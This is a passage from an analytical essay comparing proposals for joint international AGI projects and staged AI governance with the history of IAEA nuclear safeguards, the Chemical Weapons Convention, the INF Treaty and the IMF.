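3. If the members consider the pilot a success, they pay for a larger cluster and a larger model. They face the same decision again every one to two years.
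4. If the project is still going well, private and national developers join it. No law forbids them to continue alone, but chipmakers sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project.
5. The project becomes the main site for monitoring agreements with rivals such as China, which might include inspections.

Nearly all the triggers depend on a judgment of success, but Belfield doesn't say what a successful pilot would look like. He gives no specific trigger for the fifth phase. He expects the US government to make the main decisions, so it would probably also judge success. He also wants domestic regulation, an international agency and a chip agreement, so his plan puts joint development before an agreement with rivals, but not before all rules.

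The case for this order is that a project with a clear lead gives its members bargaining power and some time to be careful. According to Belfield, a rival that couldn't hope to catch up would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes. He thinks a joint project would make agreement easier than a purely American one. Washington could hardly keep a planned attack secret if it had to persuade its allies and several companies to take part. The project would also need to tell its members about the size and timing of training runs, and could share some of those records with China.

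But a lead that makes the rival want an agreement also gives the leader less reason to offer one, and the rival may still refuse. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international ownership of nuclear technology. The US lead in AI also looks smaller than it did when Belfield wrote in 2024, now that Chinese models trail American ones by only months in hacking skill and Washington has loosened its limits on chip sales to China.

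### A civilian research centre on the CERN model

A joint project could avoid much of this rivalry by not trying to build the most powerful models. Ho and colleagues based their proposed AI Safety Project on CERN. It would research ways to reduce AI's risks. They noted that companies might not give it adequate access to their models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from frontier AI laboratories. Governments would have to agree on a budget and a site, but they could begin without China and possibly without the United States.

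CERN is good evidence that governments can share expensive scientific equipment. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, which took effect the next year. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Each new accelerator has needed a separate decision, so members could raise their spending gradually. Belfield borrows this feature for his project.

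CERN's machines grew in stages, but it never acquired authority over nuclear weapons or materials. Of its founding members, Britain had already tested an atomic bomb in 1952, and France tested one in 1960. Separate negotiations produced controls on nuclear material, through the IAEA in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. CERN did help scientists work across the Cold War divide, and from 1967 it cooperated with a Soviet accelerator laboratory at Serpukhov. This was valuable, but governments could allow it because particle physics revealed few military secrets.

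AI is harder to divide in this way. A model good at finding errors in software can help repair a computer network or attack it. Belfield therefore thinks a joint frontier project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. A centre that studied only safety methods would be easier to share, though some of those methods might help developers build more capable models.

### One developer and a ban everywhere else

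*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a project that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below a limit. The paper suggests 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and member states would later track AI chips and withhold them from countries that did not comply.

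The consortium's researchers would first try to match the capabilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe. They would then move slowly towards more capable systems, stopping to wait whenever they lacked such a proof. This requirement is one of the few technical triggers in any of these plans, but it may be too strict to meet. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs, so the consortium might never leave its first stage. That might be acceptable to someone who fears superintelligence, but probably not to a government that joined for the economic benefits.

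Although MAGIC is a plan for joint development, restrictions come first. The United States and a few other countries would impose moratoria on their own developers, and these would become the basis for a treaty creating the consortium. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, argues that the cap would let the consortium do its research without getting caught in a race.

The first step is the difficult one, because the US government would have to impose a moratorium on its own companies before it knew whether China would do the same. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside, and they don't say how many countries must adopt moratoria before treaty talks begin.

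### Intelsat's temporary bargain

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, shows how a joint project can start quickly and settle its permanent rules later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's history. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that made COMSAT the system's manager and gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed support from at least some European countries.

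The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement committed everyone to negotiate again. It set a deadline of January 1969 for a report on permanent arrangements, and a conference opened that February. The new terms were meant to take effect by 1970 but did so only in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and took the management of the system away from COMSAT after a transition. The commitment to renegotiate worked despite the delay because it required governments to meet regardless of how well anyone thought the project was going.

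Both sides had expected American dominance to fade, so the Europeans were willing to wait and the Americans were keen to prolong the interim terms. The United States also had political reasons to share a system it could have built alone. It wanted a quick success in the space race and to win over developing countries, which a system imposed from Washington would have made harder.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent for control. It put no limits on military satellites, which governments built separately. Some rules also came before Intelsat, because an international conference had set aside radio frequencies for satellites in 1963. The interim agreement did rule out competing regional systems, but this provoked resistance. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if they carried no commercial service, which helped persuade European governments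 to develop their own rocket, Ariane. An AI project that used its control of chips to keep a monopoly might similarly lead other countries to develop their own chips.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively proposes a detailed plan based on this history. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban other frontier training runs in their territory. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that stopped training frontier models, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

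Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If only the founders held voting shares at first, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and the second requirement would be the only real check on it. The accompanying draft treaty omits that requirement. The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model.

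| Proposal | Who has to agree first | What starts the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies that supply chips, and leading companies | A pilot that the members consider successful |
| Safety centre on the CERN model | Governments willing to pay, and companies willing to share models | No stated condition |
| MAGIC | The United States and a few others, through national moratoria | No stated condition for the treaty, then proof that models are safe |
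| Intelsat for AGI | A coalition of US allies, which then makes a deal with Washington | New share sales for each larger training run, and permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

Only the safety centre could start without the United States, and it might then have no access to unreleased American models. The other three depend largely on Washington having a reason to share control. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but it thinks the deal is most likely if American leaders come to expect AI to start improving itself very fast. The project cannot control whether that political shift happens, and it might happen very late.

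### Why rules might have to come first

Forethought's proposed project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because it thinks having more control over how AGI is developed is worth it. But if China has not agreed to stop, doing larger runs in America gives China a reason to do larger runs too.

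Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. They argue that racing exposes a country to being overtaken, to war, and to the loss of human control over AI. In their view, China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States would be partly responsible for a race. They are writing about the United States, but the Chinese government might see little difference between an American project and an American-led one.

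However, American companies are already competing with each other, and merging them into one project could reduce the pressure to hurry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a single project could better balance development and safety research. So a joint project might slow the race between companies but speed up the race between countries. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the leading Chinese developers' pace is a response to American progress, rather than something they would keep up anyway.

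The excluded countries might also see the project as a threat. A rival could fear what the project could do in five years, even if Belfield is right that allies make a surprise attack less likely. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to help find an enemy's nuclear submarines. Even if that fear is unjustified, it could make a government quicker to use its weapons in a crisis. Governments also can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so they may disagree about who is ahead, and showing China the results of a safety test would do little to settle the disagreement.

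Another argument is that once a project has AGI, whoever controls it may no longer need the other members. Europe could wait for better terms from Intelsat because its bargaining position was improving, but America's partners might be in a much weaker position five years after AGI. They would do better to settle the permanent terms, or at least the ones that protect them, before the most powerful models exist.

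*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the joint project near the end. States first restrict AI development, and a global project is one of several possible conditions for relaxing those restrictions. Everyone outside the project would still have to obey the restrictions. This avoids a race between the project and outsiders, but it needs an agreement that includes the leading AI powers from the start. The project would also require coordination that may be unprecedented, and it could become very powerful compared with any single member.

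Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes another way to get rules first. When AI crossed certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the challenges ahead. These thresholds are a clearer trigger than any in the plans for joint development. But the nuclear test ban took two and a half years to negotiate, so a month would be enough only if governments arrived with drafts they had nearly agreed on.

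Some of the rules could be internal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project have a team, separate from the people who manage its risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Members of an allied project could agree in advance not to fund the next cluster if that estimate was above a set level. This would be a better basis for the decision than a general sense that things were going well, though the estimate would be rough and the project's managers would have reasons to want a low one.

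### Paying for restraint

The third position is that neither can come first, because governments will not give up their own frontier AI without a share in someone else's. Ho and colleagues suggested offering countries access to a joint project's technology if they accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed sharing MAGIC's scientific discoveries with every country that joined the ban.

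The Montreal Protocol offers some historical support for this. When governments decided in 1990 to phase out CFCs, they also set up a fund to help developing countries comply. They promised $160 million over three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had held out for financial help, and the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it gave them another reason to join.

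The terms in Forethought's plan show why AI is a harder case. They would pay the most per person to countries with the least AI development to give up. Half of the 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing would be split equally between them, and half according to population. If every country qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Malta would get roughly $260 million, or more than $450 per person, even though it has no frontier developers and would give up nothing. China would get about $9 billion, or some $6 per person, for giving up one of the world's two leading AI industries. China could buy more shares, however, and it might care more about the project's promise not to use AI against its sovereignty.

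Offering larger benefits might solve that problem but create another. The most valuable thing a project could offer is the model itself, and Ho and colleagues warn that spreading powerful general-purpose models gives more people the means to misuse them. Sharing medicines, other discoveries or supervised access to the model would be safer, but a country that wanted AI for military strength would value these much less.

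A country that stops its frontier training in 2028 is at a disadvantage immediately, while the joint project may have little to share until years later. By then, the project's members might see no need to keep their promise. Providing the benefits in instalments would reduce this risk. For example, a country could receive each year's supply of advanced chips after inspectors confirmed that its largest data centres had stayed within the limit the previous year. Neither side would then lose much if the other broke its word. But inspectors would need to be able to confirm compliance reliably, so at least some of the oversight has to work before the first instalment.

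## How nuclear safeguards grew from 1946 to 1997

Many staged plans for AI cite the IAEA as evidence that modest first rules can grow into intrusive inspection. The agency opened in 1957, but governments did not agree on a regular way for it to look for undeclared nuclear work until 1997. Its inspectors had wide powers on paper at the start, and governments narrowed these before extending them.

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) covers these years in detail. Fischer, a South African diplomat, helped negotiate the agency's Statute, its founding charter, and then worked at the agency until the early 1980s. The book is an insider's history, published by the agency itself, but it is fairly frank.

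### The plans of 1946

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic nuclear science once there were enforceable safeguards against military use. The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission the following January to work on the problem. Meanwhile an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, concluded that inspection would not be enough if governments controlled their own nuclear industries. It proposed an international authority to own or run every plant that could produce bomb material, and to license and inspect the rest. If no government could lawfully own such a plant, finding one would prove a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge what its owner intended.

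Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN commission in June 1946. He added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. Within a week the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls.

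The Baruch and Gromyko plans put the steps in different orders, and each order left one side at risk. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs while the Soviet Union submitted to international control. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. It was building one, under a crash programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945. In the summer of 1946, the US Congress made agreement harder still by forbidding exchanges of nuclear information, even for industrial use, until effective safeguards existed.

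In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed national reports and international inspections. Fischer compares this plan to the system governments accepted two decades later, except that the Soviet plan would also have covered the two superpowers. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate. After some 200 sessions, the commission ended its work in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

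### Atoms for Peace and the Statute

By 1953 American officials thought it was too late to verify that neither superpower had a secret stock of weapons. American companies also feared losing nuclear exports to British and Canadian rivals. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December, President Eisenhower proposed instead that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to a new agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use.

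In *Looking back*, an essay for the agency's thirtieth year, Fischer recalls that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind. The most important was to reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a decisive surprise attack. By 1957, none of the four seemed likely to be achieved soon.

The Soviet Union at first dismissed the idea. Its foreign minister, Molotov, warned that the scheme would spread stocks of weapon-grade material around the world, and the Americans could only reply that ways could be found to prevent this. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations in July 1955. In October 1956, nearly three years after the speech, 81 countries approved the Statute.

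The Statute gave the agency strong inspection powers. Inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone who worked with safeguarded items. The agency could examine plant designs, demand records and require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Its Board of Governors, a group of member states, could report violations to the UN Security Council.

But these broad powers applied only to projects that a government had placed under safeguards, usually in return for nuclear supplies, so the agency began with nothing to inspect. A country could join the agency without admitting inspectors. India opposed extensive safeguards and wanted to postpone the subject until the agency was running. It failed, but it did win a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

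### From one reactor to many kinds of plant

The agency's founders expected it to become a major supplier of nuclear material, which would have given it many projects to inspect. Instead, countries bought directly from the United States, which had signed cooperation agreements with 42 of them by the end of 1959. The United States also let the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM) inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the agency's first Director General and a former American congressman, protested to Eisenhower, but the US government cared more about strengthening Western European institutions.

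That decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support safeguards, which was to keep watch on West Germany. Moscow sided with India and other critics instead.

The Board approved its first safeguards in January 1959, for one Japanese research reactor and its fuel. Canada and Japan had arranged the deal partly to break the deadlock. After several days of argument, the Board voted 16 to 2 in favour, with 4 abstentions. Negotiating new terms for every reactor would take too long, so in January 1961 the Board adopted a general system. It covered reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors.

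Supporters of safeguards had to concede a lot in the accompanying rules for inspectors. According to Fischer (2007), the agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection. The host government could choose the inspectors' airport of entry and the roads they used, and send officials to accompany them everywhere. It could also reject particular inspectors.

In June 1963 the Soviet ambassador surprised the Board by saying that his government had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer attributes this reversal mainly to Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear industry. Soviet relations with the United States had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet government had probably come to regret helping China towards a bomb.

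With both superpowers in favour, the system grew quickly. The Board extended it to large reactors in 1964 and adopted a clearer version in 1965. It added reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966, and plants that make fuel in 1968. The United States began to insist that its customers accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. All except Japan objected at first, but they depended on American supplies. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

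These safeguards applied to particular plants and shipments. A country could admit inspectors to a reactor it had bought abroad, then build another next to it and keep them out.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and many governments feared that others would follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to renounce them and to place all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The treaty recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and did not require them to accept inspections.

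A committee of 48 governments drafted the terms of a standard safeguards agreement in eight months, finishing in March 1971. Under the new system, inspectors could follow nuclear material through a country's whole fuel cycle. The agency could make its own measurements, so it did not have to rely on the government's figures.

But West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried that inspectors would learn their companies' secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would be exempt from inspection. The treaty would have had little value without these countries. The committee therefore restricted routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in plants that a government had declared. Anything more required a special inspection, which needed either the government's consent or a decision by the Board that the inspection was urgent and essential.

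The 1971 system covered far more nuclear material than the earlier ones, but it gave inspectors less access at each plant than the Statute had envisaged. Fischer calls the rules limiting inspectors to declared plants and strategic points "crucial" because of what Iraq later hid.

Bringing in the main industrial countries took much longer than drafting the rules. The EURATOM members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1973 under which both organisations would inspect, but it took effect only in February 1977. Japan's agreement took effect that December. The need for imported fuel helped persuade these countries, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could legally export nuclear fuel to a country without nuclear weapons only if the fuel would be under IAEA safeguards. West Germany, Belgium and Italy all had reactors that needed American fuel.

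### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and had a safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel for reactors that the Soviet Union and France had supplied. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council sent in the IAEA with much stronger powers. Its inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take samples and remove documents.

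In June 1991 inspectors saw Iraqis loading uranium enrichment equipment onto lorries and driving it away. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In July the IAEA's Board found Iraq in breach of its agreement, the first such finding since safeguards began. By the end of October, the inspectors had found three separate enrichment programmes and evidence of work on a bomb design. The head of the UN commission that dealt with Iraq's other weapons estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months.

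All the weapons-usable material that Iraq had declared was still there. Ordinary safeguards had missed the programme because it didn't use this material. Another weakness was that the agency decided how often to inspect based on the amount of bomb material in each reactor, not in the country as a whole, and it visited only about twice a year. During the Gulf crisis, Iraq planned to exploit this by taking its French and Soviet fuel just after an inspection and using both to make a single bomb. The next routine inspection would have revealed that the fuel was missing, but it might have been almost six months away.

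### The Additional Protocol

In July 1991 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the Board that inspectors could probably uncover a hidden programme if they had information from governments about suspicious sites, a right to visit those sites at short notice, and the support of the Security Council.

The IAEA already had some authority to inspect undeclared sites, and in 1992 its Board confirmed that special inspections could cover them. The agency requested one in North Korea in early 1993, after its samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council responded less firmly than it had to Iraq.

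The agency then started a reform plan called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and two-year schedule. In 1995 the Board accepted the measures that needed no new agreement, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors could already enter. The agency needed more legal authority for the others, and the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Several industrial countries without nuclear weapons resisted for much the same reason as in 1970, since their companies would bear more of the burden than competitors in the nuclear-weapon states.

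A government that accepts the Protocol has to describe all the buildings on its nuclear sites and report certain nuclear research, even if it involves no nuclear material. It also has to report the manufacture of sensitive equipment, such as parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. Joining is voluntary, and about 140 countries have done so.

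This could have made a big difference at Tuwaitha. An inspector checking the reactor fuel there in 1989 could have counted the fuel assemblies, compared them with the operator's records and checked that the agency's seals were intact. But the reactors stood at one end of the centre, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest, where Iraqi scientists were doing important parts of the weapons work. The inspector had no routine right to go behind the bank. She would have reported, correctly, that no declared fuel was missing.

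Under the Protocol, Iraq would have had to list the buildings behind the bank and say what they were for. If it called one a workshop, an inspector could have asked to see it at two hours' notice and wiped the surfaces with a cloth. Removing every particle of enriched uranium from a building is difficult, so laboratory analysis of the cloth might well have exposed the lie. If Iraq had left the building off its list, the agency could have compared the list with satellite images from a member government.

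The Protocol would probably have made it much harder for Iraq to hide weapons work at Tuwaitha, but without intelligence the agency might still have missed the enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Tarmiya was not part of a declared nuclear site, so inspectors would have needed a reason to suspect it before they could ask to take samples there. Even then, a day's notice might have given Iraq time to remove equipment by lorry.

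The IAEA has little power to enforce safeguards. Its Statute lets it impose a few sanctions of its own, but it depends on the Security Council for serious pressure. Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), reviewing Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, *Inspectors for Peace*, slightly overstates this weakness in saying that the IAEA has no means of stopping or punishing offenders. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021 and suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for five months.

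### Was the growth incremental?

| Step | What inspectors could do before | What they could do after | Main cause | Who resisted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans of 1946 | Nothing | Nothing | The first atomic bombs | The Soviet Union, while the United States refused to disarm first | More than three years, without agreement |
| Statute, 1956 | Nothing | Enter any place connected with a safeguarded project, though none existed | Eisenhower's offer to share nuclear technology | India, France, and at first the Soviet Union | Nearly three years |
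| First general system, 1961 | Inspect one Japanese reactor | Inspect small reactors where governments agreed | Demand for standard terms | India and the Soviet Union | Three and a half years from the agency's opening |
| Facility-based system, 1965–68 | Inspect small reactors | Inspect reactors of any size, reprocessing plants and fuel plants where governments agreed | Soviet support and American pressure on customers | Most American customers | Five years from the Soviet reversal |
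| Treaty system, 1971 | Inspect particular plants and shipments | Check all declared material in a country, mostly at strategic points | Fear that more countries would get the bomb | West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries | Eight months to draft, nearly seven years to cover EURATOM and Japan |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Check declared material | Visit other buildings and take samples at short notice | Iraq, then North Korea | Industrial countries without nuclear weapons | Nearly six years |

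Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes nuclear safeguards as growing incrementally. It says that the first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, that later ones were extensive and intrusive, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined the IAEA. Belfield thinks an AI agency could develop the same way. The membership figure is weak evidence for this, since India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but keep important parts of their nuclear programmes closed to inspectors. The expansion of safeguards from one reactor to whole countries is better evidence.

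Methods carried over from one stage to the next. Fischer notes that the facility-based system gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty tested procedures to build on, which probably helped the 1970 committee finish quickly. The agency also closed some gaps without a crisis. In September 1981 its Director General told the Board that inspectors could not verify the use of fuel at one reactor in Pakistan and another in India. Both governments later accepted extra measures, which solved the problem.

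On the rival reading, a grand design failed in 1946 and governments then made a series of bargains, often after a shock. The causes in the table mostly support this view. Fischer himself observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well, and accepted a larger role for it when things went badly.

The twenty years after 1971 are the hardest part of the history to reconcile with Belfield's expectation that early AI institutions will create their own pressure to close loopholes. Routine inspections were limited to declared plants throughout this period. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha, claiming that Iraq would use it to make plutonium between inspections. The bombing drew attention to what inspectors might be missing in Iraq, but the Board did not give them wider access until after the Gulf War.

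It seems that safeguards methods developed gradually, while governments widened the inspectors' reach in a few large steps, when a rival worried them or a supplier insisted. Having an agency in place still mattered because it could act quickly once governments wanted it to. For example, the Security Council gave the IAEA its task in Iraq on 3 April 1991, and the first inspection began on 15 May.

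Governments had already tried for a stronger start in 1946, and India and France thought even the Statute went too far, so this history does not show that governments should have held out for more. But the slow route had a drawback, since the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

The IAEA's safety standards are a closer match for common AI rules than its first safeguards, which Belfield likens to agreements that would harmonise national rules on AI safety and security. These standards did not lead to compulsory inspection. The Board separated them from safeguards in 1959. According to Fischer, they remained compulsory only for operations that the agency assisted or had been asked to cover, and the agency's later rules made no provision for checking compliance even there.

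The Baruch Plan would have put inspectors in the United States and the Soviet Union, but the system that governments eventually built concentrated on countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and China opened some civilian plants to the IAEA in the 1980s, but they chose which ones. If AI inspection grew in the same way, inspectors might gain excellent access to countries that build no frontier models and very little to the American and Chinese developers that do. The United States and the Soviet Union started inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988 under a separate bilateral treaty. That treaty is probably a closer precedent for inspecting the leading AI developers than the IAEA is.

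## International regimes that began with full powers

American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, and they had their full powers within a month of the treaty taking effect. If other regimes have also started with full powers, defenders of a staged pathway for AI need to explain why governments shouldn't try the same.

### A test for full powers

A regime counts as fully formed if its main power to inspect, judge or bind was in force on its first day. The main power is the one that would most worry a government planning to break the rules. The first day is when the treaty took effect or its organisation opened, whichever came later. The power must apply to every member without a further agreement. This rules out the IAEA, whose inspectors could at first go only where a government had separately accepted them.

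The test looks only at what a regime could do, so a regime can pass it with a power that nobody ever uses.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, almost a century after the first agreement to restrict gas weapons (SIPRI 1997). It bans possession as well as use, and members must destroy their stocks under supervision. Its organisation, the OPCW in The Hague, had strong powers from the start. Members must declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants, and inspectors routinely visit declared sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

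The rules make a challenge inspection hard to stop. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that blocking one takes three-quarters of the Executive Council, a group of member states. This means 31 of the Council's 41 members would have to vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The accused government can't turn the team away. It can cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but it then has to make a reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.

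Many members were slow to meet their obligations at first. The United States was late to pass the necessary law and declare its chemical industry, and at the end of 1999 almost a third of members' first declarations were still missing. Trapp says that many governments had underestimated the work, and some thought they had nothing to do after ratifying. The OPCW mostly responded with help, such as visits to collect declarations on the spot, but 97 members still lacked some of the required national measures in 2013. Routine inspections went better. The OPCW completed its thousandth inspection in July 2001, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks.

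In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked for one. A government that requests an inspection may reveal what its spies know, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. A 1998 US law also weakened the power by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection in the United States that might threaten national security.

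Challenge inspections may still have deterred some cheating, though that effect would be hard to detect. But when attackers used sarin and chlorine in the Syrian civil war, the OPCW relied on special fact-finding missions rather than challenge inspections. In 2018 its members voted, over Russian objections, to let it identify who was responsible for such attacks. This significant new power came 21 years after the treaty took effect.

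### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. When it took effect on 1 June 1988, each government gave the other an updated list of its missiles, with their locations, dimensions and photographs. Inspectors then checked the lists by counting what was at each site. They visited all 130 Soviet and 31 American sites between 1 July and 29 August, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

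*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history (Harahan, 1993), describes four other kinds of inspection. Inspectors watched the destruction of missiles, confirmed that bases had closed, made as many as twenty short-notice visits a year, and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a similar but legal missile. Up to thirty Americans could monitor the factory's gates day and night, but they couldn't go inside.

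Both governments used all five kinds of inspection, and by May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The main gap was that inspectors could not demand to see suspicious sites that were not on the lists.

The powers also shrank. The yearly quota of short-notice visits fell from twenty to fifteen and then to ten, and inspections ended in 2001, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it no longer had the right to inspect. It withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A regime that starts strong may therefore weaken, and an AI agreement would need inspections that last as long as the limits they verify.

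### The International Monetary Fund

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed on binding rules for the International Monetary Fund. The Fund began operating on 1 March 1947. Each member set an official value for its currency and needed the Fund's consent to change that value by more than 10 percent. The pound started at $4.03, so Britain needed consent to lower it below about $3.63. A member that broke the rules could lose its right to borrow from the Fund and eventually its membership.

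The Fund used these powers. In January 1948 France devalued the franc in a way the Fund had opposed, and France lost access to the Fund's money until 1954. The Fund treated Britain, a more important member, more gently. In September 1949 Britain cut the pound to $2.80 after giving the Fund about a day's notice, and the Fund agreed.

Another central rule required members to let people exchange currencies freely to pay for trade, but it hardly applied at first. Most members used an exemption meant for the transition from war, and the main Western European countries kept using it until 1961. In his memoir *The Bretton Woods Debates*, Mikesell (1994), an economist who worked on the plans at the US Treasury, calls the Fund "largely irrelevant" for its first fifteen years. Europe's recovery depended much more on American aid under the Marshall Plan. The Fund passes the test, though only just, because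 its control over exchange rates was in force when it opened.

The Fund never used its power to declare a currency scarce. It could do this if it was running out of the currency, and members could then restrict their purchases from the country that issued it. The clause would mainly have hurt the United States, since much of the world was short of dollars for a decade after the war.

### What came before the first day

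Each of these regimes took years to set up. The Fund opened a little over five years after the US Treasury's first outline. The INF Treaty took effect six and a half years after formal talks began, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect seventeen years after a working group formed in Geneva in 1980.

The American and British governments did most of the preparation for the Fund. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury and the British economist John Maynard Keynes drew up rival plans, and their governments settled the main issues by April 1944, largely on American terms. Mikesell recalls that at Bretton Woods the American, British and Canadian delegates quickly rejected most proposals that conflicted with this deal. Many of the other industrial countries had only governments in exile, which carried little weight. Britain, which badly needed American money, made its acceptance conditional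 on a large loan or grant and got a loan of $3.75 billion.

White's draft of April 1942 would have given the Fund even wider powers. The Fund could have rejected a member's banking or price policies if they threatened serious trouble with foreign payments, and members would have had to start reducing trade barriers within a year. The governments dropped both ideas during the negotiations.

The INF talks nearly failed when the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as American missiles were arriving in Europe. Talks resumed only in March 1985. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the Soviets agreed in principle to intrusive inspection at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The United States had by then been proposing on-site inspections for more than thirty years.

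One small step preceded the INF Treaty. In September 1986, 35 states agreed in the Stockholm Document to let one another inspect large military exercises, and they carried out five inspections in 1987. Harahan contrasts this with the INF Treaty, which gave the two superpowers the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

The inspectorate took only months to set up. About forty American officers and enlisted staff and two civilians started work in a vacant office in February 1988, held mock inspections in the spring and were ready by July. They could do this partly because the armed forces already had people who spoke Russian or had served in missile units. An AI inspectorate might be just as quick to set up if governments already employed people who knew how large data centres work.

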